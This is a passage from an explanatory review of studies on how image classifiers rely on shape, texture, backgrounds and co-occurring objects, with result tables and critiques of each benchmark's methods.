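Burgert and colleagues measured feature reliance directly by weakening a cue in ordinary photographs and recording how much accuracy a network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts what they call global shape, the overall arrangement. A 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts what they call local shape, the form of parts such as heads and wheels. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

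The researchers selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people saw each photograph in one randomly chosen version for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. They then picked a category name or "not clear". For a network, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in a category and counted the answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 0.5. The table gives the share of ordinary accuracy that remained.

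| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

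The ordinary ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 28% without local shape. Taking its highest-scoring category as the answer, with no threshold, raised these figures to 84% and 36%. The averages across all 1,000 ImageNet classes were lower, at 62% and 24%, which suggests that the hand-picked photographs were easier than most. In 88% of the classes, accuracy depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions include corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls.

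The modern training recipe, which ran for 600 epochs with much stronger data augmentation, more than doubled how much accuracy ResNet-50 kept without local shape, so the architecture alone does not cause the weakness. But some of the augmentations blank out a rectangle or paste in a piece of another picture, which resembles shuffling tiles, so part of the gain may come from the network being used to such images. The ViT kept about as much accuracy without local shape as the modern ResNet-50. The CLIP ViT came closest to people in both shape conditions and the texture condition.

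Shuffling also adds straight lines where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied only the lines onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%, so both the lines and the lost arrangement matter. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the lines and 35% with full shuffling, so its loss comes mostly from the lost arrangement.

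The definitions of the cues are also a problem. A bilateral filter preserves strong edges, so it would leave a zebra's stripes largely intact, although most people would call them texture. Small tiles cut through coarse patterns as well as body parts. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that texture can survive their filter, so what they call local shape overlaps with what Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture. Some of the disagreement between the two studies is therefore about terminology.

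Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on five medical and five satellite image collections, with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each. They rescaled accuracy so that chance counted as 0 and ordinary accuracy as 1, because the collections differ in their number of classes. Medical classifiers relied most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Removing texture harmed those trained on tissue slides and blood cells more than those trained on retinas and skin. Satellite classifiers lost a lot of accuracy when either texture or colour was removed, but removing local shape harmed them less than it harmed photograph classifiers. This is plausible, as fields and housing areas differ mainly in surface pattern. Training first on ImageNet made satellite classifiers up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour. For these tasks, relying strongly on texture may be the correct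 solution.

### What a ratio hides

Shape bias is a ratio, so it cannot show how often a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%.

Restricting the answers to 16 categories also hides recognition failures. If a network's best guesses for an image are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". With all labels allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. The restriction matches the test given to people, who also chose from 16 categories, but it makes many images that a network could not recognise look like evidence of its preference for shape or texture.

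Kim and colleagues built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, with 300 images for each. For a shape image, software isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the boundary, and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images. With all labels allowed, CNNs recognised 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images on average.

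Their score uses the rank *r* of the correct label in the network's full list of guesses. A correct first guess counts 1, a second guess ½ and a hundredth guess 1/100. Averaging over the *N* images for each cue gives:

shape sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*(shape)

texture sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*(texture)

Shape preference is then shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. The table compares these sensitivities with the usual shape bias on the old images, using the restricted list of answers.

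| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 × 9 patches | 0.052 | 0.719 | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.563 | 0.568 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 0.725 | 0.514 | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.831 | 0.674 | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.429 | 0.503 | 73.8% |

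The last two rows show how badly the ratio can mislead. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with tiny changes computed to cause errors. At its strongest, it raised the shape bias to 73.8% but made the network worse at recognising both shape and texture. Modern training made the network better at recognising both but slightly lowered its shape bias. Among the ResNet-50 variants, sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture each correlated positively with ImageNet accuracy. Compressing networks by storing their weights less precisely raised the usual shape bias but lowered accuracy and both sensitivities.

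Among transformers, Swin-B, which combines information over gradually larger areas, scored higher than a plain ViT of similar design on both shape (0.805 against 0.719) and texture (0.751 against 0.642). CNNs whose units respond to a larger part of the image were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture.

REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. The cues no longer compete, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue alone and cannot show which one the network would follow in a conflict. White contours on black are unlike photographs, so a low shape score may partly reflect unfamiliar images. Shape and texture come from different classes, so the difficulty of the cue is mixed with the difficulty of the class. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive classes, the benchmark no longer detected any effect of training on images that favour shape. They validated it partly by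 checking that several training methods raised shape preference as they expected, but that expectation is open to dispute. The measure of Burgert and colleagues and the earlier one by Tartaglini and colleagues both failed this check.

### Matching the damage

Removing a cue can lower accuracy because the network depends on it, or because the operation destroyed more of the picture. Burgert and colleagues measured that the bilateral filter left 52% of the fine detail, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left 18% of the edge structure, which suggests such an imbalance. People's accuracy also fell far more with shuffling than with the filter, although this may be because people rely on shape.

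*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such measures cannot put the two operations on one scale. For example, moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers its edge scores without making the object any harder to recognise. The paper proposes comparing operations that make the categories equally hard to tell apart, as measured by its Semantic Degradation Index (SDI).

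The calculation starts from 800 clean photographs in 16 categories, selected by the same method as before. A fixed formula, with no neural network, describes each photograph by the strength of its patterns at several scales in 21 regions of the picture. Two standard statistical steps then reduce this description to at most 15 numbers chosen to separate the categories as well as possible. Every altered photograph goes through the same steps, with the settings from the clean photographs. Separability is

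*J* = *S*_B ÷ (*S*_W + ε)

*S*_B = Σ *n*ₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

*S*_W = Σ ‖*z*ᵢ − μₖ‖²

Here *z*ᵢ is the point for image *i*, μₖ the mean of category *k*, *n*ₖ its number of images and μ the overall mean, while ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *S*_B measures how far apart the categories lie and *S*_W how widely the images scatter within them. The index is

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) ÷ *J*(clean)

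If an operation lowers *J* from 4 to 1, its SDI is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to disrupt texture and grid distortion, which smoothly warps the picture, to disrupt shape. They varied the strength of both and compared settings with similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4) lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, CNNs depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

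Matching the damage explains only part of the reversal, because four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping at the unmatched example settings, where ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. The choice of shape operation seems to matter more. Warping and 6 × 6 shuffling lower the edge-similarity score almost equally, to 0.22 and 0.21 of its original value, yet ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under warping in one study and 28% under shuffling in the other. Warping keeps neighbouring parts joined, whereas shuffling separates them. Burgert and colleagues also tried Gaussian blur, paired with rotated tiles, and reported much the same pattern as with their main operations.

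Jiang and colleagues fitted the SDI's reduced space, which first keeps up to 512 components, to the same 800 clean photographs that set the baseline, so the space can separate the categories partly through chance features of those photographs. Even a harmless alteration might then scatter the points and raise the SDI. If this happens more with warping than with blur, matching on the SDI pairs a mild warp with a damaging blur and makes CNNs look more dependent on texture than they are; the reverse would make them look less dependent. Scoring new, unaltered photographs in the same space would show how large the error is.

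The features are also hand-designed, so equal SDI need not mean equal loss for a person or a CNN. Three other measures of the separation between categories gave broadly similar trends, so the exact formula matters less. Blur also cut the gradient correlation, one of the two shape scores, to 57% of its original value, so part of the loss under blur may come from softened contours rather than lost texture. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models, photographs and features they used.

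### What the three studies support together

None of these tests justifies treating ResNet-50's shape bias as the share of ordinary photographs it classifies by shape. The network recognises isolated contours and isolated textures about equally well, and it loses accuracy when either cue is degraded. Which loss is larger depends on how experimenters define texture and whether they shuffle or warp the image. A general ranking of shape above texture, or the reverse, has weak support until someone tests the same networks with all these operations, calibrated in several ways.

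Comparisons between networks on identical altered images are more reliable, because the damage is the same for every network. Burgert and colleagues found that modern training makes a ResNet-50 less dependent on each cue, and Kim and colleagues found that it makes the network more sensitive to both cues. In the tests of Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept on average 84% of their accuracy under the example blur and five CNNs kept 68%, though the two groups also differed in training. Supporting a claim that a newer model has overcome texture bias therefore requires its accuracy on each cue, because shape bias can also rise when a model gets worse at both.

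## Reliance on the background

A background is easier to change than a texture because it is not part of the object. Experimenters can use photographs taken in new places, which look natural, but the light, the camera and the object's pose often change along with the scenery. They can also cut out the object and paste it onto a new background, which changes only the scenery but leaves editing marks. In the studies below, the background is everything outside the object, including other objects nearby.

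### Camera traps at new locations

The animal classifiers in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* did poorly at new camera-trap locations. The paper used 57,868 photographs from 20 traps in the American Southwest to train and test a CNN on 15 animal classes, such as coyote and bobcat. The training photographs came from ten locations on even-numbered days. One test set came from the same locations on odd-numbered days, and another came from nine new locations. All the traps stood in one region, so the photographs from new locations showed the same species in different surroundings.

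| Share of wrong answers | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped out of the photograph | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Whole photograph, any frame of the sequence correct | 14.92% | 28.69% |
| Cropped animal, any frame of the sequence correct | 5.52% | 12.06% |

The error roughly doubled at new locations. Cropping the images to the animals removed most of the scenery and cut the increase from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background caused part of the failure. It cannot have caused all of it, because the error on cropped animals was still 2.4 times as high at new locations. Cameras, lighting and poses also varied between sites, and the crops still contained some scenery. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the increase.

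Adding more training images from the same locations improved accuracy at new locations only a little. Accuracy on cropped animals was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers estimated that a network needed about 500 training examples of a species to reach a given error rate at familiar locations and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones.

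Detecting animals transferred to new locations much better than identifying their species. An object detector scored 77.1 out of 100 at familiar locations and 70.2 at new ones. When the researchers kept only its most confident detection from each short burst of frames, the scores were 84.8 and 84.1. Building on this difference, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* to run one general animal detector everywhere and train a separate classifier for each new region on a small set of labelled images. They attributed the failures in new regions to both unfamiliar species and unfamiliar backgrounds.

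### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Camera-trap images cannot show how much of a loss in accuracy comes from the background alone. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the background from that of the object by recombining objects and backgrounds from ImageNet. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish).

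They first cut out each object with GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline. To make a background without an object, they deleted the box around the object and filled the hole with copies of the largest strip of scenery outside it. They then pasted each object onto a background from another picture. In one test set the background came from a random picture of the same class, and in another it came from a picture of a random class. The background gap is:

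background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

For a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs from the nine classes, the gap was 89.9% − 75.6% = 14.3 points. The same network scored 96.3% on the original photographs, so pasting an object onto even a suitable background lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The gap excludes this drop because it compares two kinds of pasted image.

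The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points.

Backgrounds are also informative without any object. Networks trained only on backgrounds were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy comes from the size of the box deleted to remove the object, since a network trained on objects against plain black still reached about 23% on the background-only images.

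#### The 87.5% figure

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background misled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects. The 87.5% figure is a worst case, and trying more backgrounds can only raise it. With one random background per object, the ResNet-50 above was still right three times in four.

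A similar limit applies to their finding that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set needed the background for about 35% of test images, meaning that it classified the original photograph correctly but failed when the object was placed on a random background. That network was weak, with 53.6% accuracy on random backgrounds. The better-trained ResNet-50 failed on only 24.4% of the random-background images in total, so it can have needed the background for at most 24.4%. The editing marks also caused some of these failures.

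#### Training on random backgrounds

If the background does not predict the label during training, using it does not help a network classify the training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on objects pasted onto random backgrounds and compared it with networks trained on other versions of the same images.

| Trained on | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Background gap | Background only |
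|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 20.2 | 40.54% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 23.0 | 41.58% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% | −0.2 | 14.62% |

Training on random backgrounds removed the gap but lowered accuracy on original photographs by 12.7 points. A network trained on objects pasted onto suitable backgrounds (middle row) lost 10.9 points on original photographs, although its background gap did not shrink. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training on pasted pictures and testing on unedited ones, rather than from losing the information in the background. With cleaner cut-outs, or a mixture of pasted and ordinary pictures, background randomisation might reduce accuracy much less than this experiment suggests.

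Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy on ordinary images were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they tended to be less easily misled by a wrong background.

### Semantic distance

ImageNet-9 backgrounds either match the object's class or do not, though a sheep is less out of place in a cow pasture than in a swimming pool. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k in *How Far Is Too Far?* to measure the effect of increasing mismatch. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the missing scenery with software under human supervision, and collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes.

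Their measure of distance comes from the classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class, and it computes a class's score by multiplying the network's description of the image by that list. Two classes with similar lists get high scores on similar images. For classes *i* and *j*, with lists *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ, the distance is:

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) ÷ (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖)

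Bersch and colleagues put the distances between classes from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked all the other classes by their distance from the class of the original object. If the background comes from a photograph of a bird, other birds get low rank numbers and unrelated objects get high ones.

They tested 35 models, including CNNs, ViTs and one CLIP model, on 953,862 combinations. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower (14.5 on average) at the 25 farthest ranks than at the 25 nearest. Statistical adjustment for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out reduced the average drop to 9.9 points.

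Eight of the tested models also supplied weights for the distance measure, which could make the result circular. The fall was 15.4 points for those eight and 13.3 for models from unrelated families, so the overlap is not the main cause. Bersch and colleagues also trained a classifying layer on top of each of three separately trained networks that learn without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE). Distances built from these networks gave falls of 8 to 12 points.

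Accuracy fell at first and then rose again when the researchers used other definitions of distance, ranking the classes by CLIP's similarity scores for their names, by their position in the WordNet hierarchy, or by how closely example photographs of the classes resemble each other. The steady decline therefore holds for distance as classifiers represent it, and no one has tested whether people would order the backgrounds in the same way.

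#### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that hurt

The decline is an average, and many backgrounds do not show it. Bersch and colleagues computed the correlation between distance and accuracy for each of 260 backgrounds. It was negative for 184, meaning accuracy tended to fall as the inserted object became less related to the scene. For the other 76 it was zero or positive, and for 25 of those it was above 0.5.

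Nature scenes mostly hurt recognition of unrelated objects, while scenes with rooms, roads and other human surroundings more often had the opposite effect. This may be because many kinds of objects can plausibly appear in a living room but few can appear in the open sea, though the researchers did not test this. A positive correlation means only that unrelated objects did better on a background than related ones, not that the background made an object easier to recognise than no background at all.

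#### Objects that a ViT finds and then loses

A network may fail on an unusual background because it never detects the object, or because it detects the object but gives more weight to the scenery. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, which uses 196 patches per image. An extra vector, the summary token, gathers information from the patches, and the last layer predicts the class from it. The researchers applied that layer to each patch separately to see which class the patch supported.

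In some wrong answers, called found-but-lost, many patches supported the correct class. That class was among the summary token's five highest-scoring classes in 98.7% of these cases, usually ranked second. At the final layer, the patches moved further towards the correct class while the summary token moved away from it.

The researchers then tried a rule that replaces the model's first choice with its second if the two scores are close, the patches supporting the second choice are more tightly clustered than those supporting the first, and the two classes are not near neighbours. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on 75,000 images, but the researchers had tuned the rule on the same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller. The rule also helped four other ViTs, including one without a summary token.

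This is good evidence that the patches often retain useful information about the object, but it does not show why the final answer fails to reflect it. Found-but-lost errors also explain only a small part of the decline with distance. Most of the additional errors at large distances occurred on images in which few patches supported the object's class.

### CounterAnimal and its critics

ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k use edited pictures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead collected unedited animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand and looked for pairs of backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy differed. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 photographs on common backgrounds and 5,926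 on uncommon ones. The model they used for the search recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

The table gives accuracy when the model must choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The letter in a ViT's name gives its size (B is smaller than L), and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Common surroundings | Uncommon surroundings | Drop in points |
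|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
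| ConvNeXt-L (a CNN) | ImageNet labels | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy. Training on more data did not reliably reduce the loss, but training on strictly filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, did. ImageNet-trained models generally lost less than CLIP models that were similarly accurate on the common surroundings, so Wang and colleagues caution against assuming that CLIP is always more robust.

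That comparison favours the ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues kept only classes and backgrounds on which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than five points, so the set targets that model's weaknesses, many of which other CLIP models probably share. A set chosen in the same way from an ImageNet model's errors might reverse the result. The selection is reasonable for a test aimed at CLIP, which is what they wanted, but it makes the set unsuitable for ranking CLIP against other kinds of model.

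Wang and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training objective does not stop models from relying on backgrounds. When a caption names the animal and most pictures of that animal share a background, the model can use the background as well as the animal to match pictures to captions. They proved this for a simplified model with linear encoders, one core feature and one spurious feature. They then trained existing CLIP models further on pictures in which a background colour went with the class 80% of the time. Training with CLIP's objective made the models no more robust than ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the colour.

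#### What else differs between the photographs

A flamingo standing in water and a flamingo flying across the sky differ in more than background, so the background may not explain every error on CounterAnimal. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find out how many of these errors come from the background. Their method groups an image's patches into a few regions, hides one region at a time from the model and measures how much the match with the predicted label weakens. They count an error as background-driven if the important regions lie mostly outside the object.

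Agarwal and colleagues tested a CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, which misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common surroundings and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the uncommon set. By this count, these errors make up about 2.0% of all photographs in the common set and 3.4% in the uncommon set, so they explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the sets. Confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, account for 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that viewpoint, size and similar classes matter more than the background.

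Their count probably understates the effect of the background, because it includes only errors in which the scenery led the model to a wrong answer. A missing background can also cause errors. Suppose a model needs both white fur and snow to choose "polar bear" over "brown bear". Shown a polar bear on grass, it answers "brown bear" because of the animal's shape. The regions important to that answer are on the animal, so the method records the error as a confusion between similar classes.

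Hiding the background in both sets of images avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did so with OCCAM, which isolates the object with a mask before classifying it. In two large CLIP models, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon surroundings was about 10 points for one and 6 for the other, with or without OCCAM. Most of the gap in these models must therefore come from differences that remain without the background, such as the animals' poses. The result does not show how much of the larger drops in smaller models comes from the background.

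*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reuses the CounterAnimal photographs. It trains models on pairs of similar species, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken, with each species in only one kind of surroundings, and tests them mainly with the surroundings reversed. A model can fail this test because it learned the background or because the animals' poses also changed.

### Swapping backgrounds and shrinking objects

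Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR to vary one property at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. The accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of this loss may come from changes to the object, because an image-editing model can alter the object while it redraws the surroundings.

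Even here, the background caused only 15.6% of the errors, though this was more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. The share rose when the researchers also made the object smaller. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, shrinking the object lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the share of background-driven errors from 15.7% to 30.2%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much, to 30.3%, but raised that share only to 17.1%. A smaller object provides less evidence, and the background fills more of the picture. This fits the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks favour the cue covering the larger area. *Corner Cases* (2025) tests the same combination by varying the size of ImageNet objects on backgrounds from other classes.

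Patch size also mattered. With small objects, 50.7% of a ViT-B/32's errors were due to the background, compared with 30.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data. This may be because larger patches mix more of the background with a small object. Greater model size did not solve the problem, as the background still accounted for 32.7% of errors in the largest CLIP model compared.

Cropping images around the object usually raised accuracy slightly on COVAR, and in the camera-trap study it more than halved the error at both familiar and new locations. Cropping removes background and also enlarges the object, so neither experiment shows which of the two changes helped.

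### When the background is legitimate evidence

Classifiers also lose accuracy when they have no background to use. Bersch and colleagues placed cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and random noise. Six representative models scored about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with little difference between the three backgrounds. The ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-9 experiments fell from 96.3% on original photographs to 84.1% on objects against black. Random scenes, which can mislead the model, lowered its accuracy further, to 75.6%.

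These losses put a rough upper limit on how much the background contributes to ordinary accuracy. Part of each loss comes from imperfect cut-outs and from showing objects on plain black backgrounds, which were rare in training. The rest probably comes from removing useful information. People use context too, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.

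Whether using the background is a mistake therefore depends on how well it predicts the label where people will use the classifier. In the invented example from the first section, grass was 19-to-1 evidence for a cow and outweighed a camel-like shape. Suppose people then use the classifier in a region where only 60% of cows stand on grass and 60% of camels on sand. Grass now favours a cow by 1.5 to 1, while the shape favours a camel by 5.7 to 1, so "camel" is right about 79% of the time for a camel-like shape on grass. A classifier that still counts grass as 19-to-1 evidence will keep answering "cow".

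Camera traps present the same choice. A research team that never moves its cameras could reasonably let a classifier learn which species visit each site, but a team that sets up new cameras every season needs one that recognises the animal itself. Even at familiar locations, though, the classifier given the whole scene made more than twice as many errors as the one given only the cropped animal.

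## Reliance on objects that appear alongside the target

Photographs often show the labelled object with a second one, such as skis with a person, a keyboard with a mouse, or a hummingbird with a feeder. If the second object is common in pictures of one class and rare in the others, it predicts the label, as grass does for cows, and standard training rewards a network for using it. The second object may even be the easier cue, because it can be larger, as a skier is than the skis, and Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour the larger cue.

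The ImageNet-9 experiments treated everything outside the target object as one background. Unlike a meadow or a sky, an object that appears alongside the target has its own outline, so an experimenter can remove, move or add it without changing the rest of the scene.

### Recognising an object without its companion

COCO-Stuff is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 171 categories, usually several per picture. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, counted 2,209 of its pictures that show skis with a person and only 29 that show skis without one. They trained a ResNet-50 to list every category in a picture, then measured how much its confidence in a category *b* depended on a companion *z*:

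bias(*b*, *z*) = average *p*(*b*) with *z* present ÷ average *p*(*b*) with *z* absent

Both averages cover only pictures that contain *b*, and *p*(*b*) is the probability that the network gives to *b*. For skis and people the ratio was 2.28, so the network was more than twice as confident about skis when a person was in the picture. The researchers chose the 20 categories with the highest ratios and tested the network on each with and without its companion. They scored it by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the test pictures by the network's confidence in a category. The score is 100 if every picture with the category ranks above every picture without it.

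| Category | Companion | Bias ratio | Score with companion | Score without companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Keyboard | Mouse | 2.25 | 85.0 | 44.6 |
| Microwave | Oven | 2.08 | 60.9 | 35.3 |
| Average of all 20 | | | 66.2 | 24.5 |

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and got similar averages, 65.0 and 23.9. Their counts also show a problem with the comparison. The test set has 984 pictures of skis with a person and 9 of skis without one, and both tests mix these with the same 39,511 pictures that contain no skis. A network that detected 90% of skis in either case and wrongly reported skis in 0.1% of the other pictures would produce about 40 false alarms in each test. With a person,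 it would make 886 correct detections, so 96% of its reports would be right. Without one, it would make only 8, so 17% would be right. Average precision would therefore fall steeply even for a network that ignored the person.

The bias ratio avoids this problem because it compares the network's confidence directly. It still compares different photographs, which can differ in more than the accompanying objects. Singh and colleagues note, for example, that skateboards without a rider appear from more varied viewpoints. The 20 categories are also the most extreme cases in the collection, so their average overstates how much accompanying objects matter for a typical category.

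Singh and colleagues retrained the network in several ways. Deleting every training picture in which one of the 20 categories appeared with its companion raised the average score on pictures without companions to 28.4, but lowered the score on pictures with companions to 28.7. In the reproduction, the score with companions fell only to 59.6. Weighting the rare training pictures without a companion ten times as heavily gave scores of 30.4 without companions and 60.8 with them.

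The paper's own method, feature splitting, scored 28.8 when the companion object was absent and 66.0 when it was present, so it barely lowered the score in the second case. The final layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 values as input. When a training picture shows skis without a person, the method holds half of these values at their recent average, so the network has to learn to recognize skis from the other half. The network uses both halves for every other picture. The score for skis without a person rose from 2.8 to 27.0.

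The reproduction found a similar average gain, but the gain depended on the extra weight that the method also gives to the rare pictures. Splitting without the extra weight scored 23.6, slightly below standard training, and the extra weight without splitting scored 24.0. The reproduction found no gain on a collection of animal photographs labelled with attributes such as "spots".

### Moving an object into another scene

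Comparing the same photograph with and without a pasted object avoids the differences between separate photographs. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) used this method to test object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and give each box a class name and a confidence score. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into another at many positions, and compared the detections before and after.

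"The Elephant in the Room" (Rosenfeld et al., 2018) pastes an elephant into an image of a living room and moves it across the scene. The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labeled it a chair at one. Its output also changed for objects that the elephant did not touch. It stopped detecting a cup and some books, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

To estimate how common such changes are, the researchers moved pasted objects in steps of five pixels across 29 photographs. At each position they matched the new boxes with the original ones of the same class and averaged the overlap between them, scoring a missing box as zero. An average below 0.5 counted as a change. Detection of the original objects changed at 20.6% of all positions, and at 4.5% of those where the pasted object covered none of them. Most, but not all, of the disruption therefore came from hiding other objects.

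One explanation is that a detector describes each object using features from a wider area around it. In one photograph, a detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the detector's box did not change the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that interference from these surrounding features causes most of the effects they saw.

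Other explanations do not involve learned associations between objects. Pasting leaves sharp edges, which are unusual in photographs. Detectors also discard any box that overlaps a more confident one, so hiding one object can bring back a box that would otherwise have been dropped. An elephant in a living room may also be too strange a test, so the researchers copied objects to new places within their own photographs as well. In one case, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". This looks like reliance on the television, but the researchers show this test on only four randomly chosen photographs.

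*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) suggests that an object's position can also cause detectors to miss it. The study used image generation to add objects to street photographs and tested Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a written prompt. Even when every added object was a robot, the misses clustered in particular parts of each street, and those parts differed between scenes. A detector may therefore miss an out-of-place object because of its location rather than what else is in the picture.

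### Finding companion cues across ImageNet

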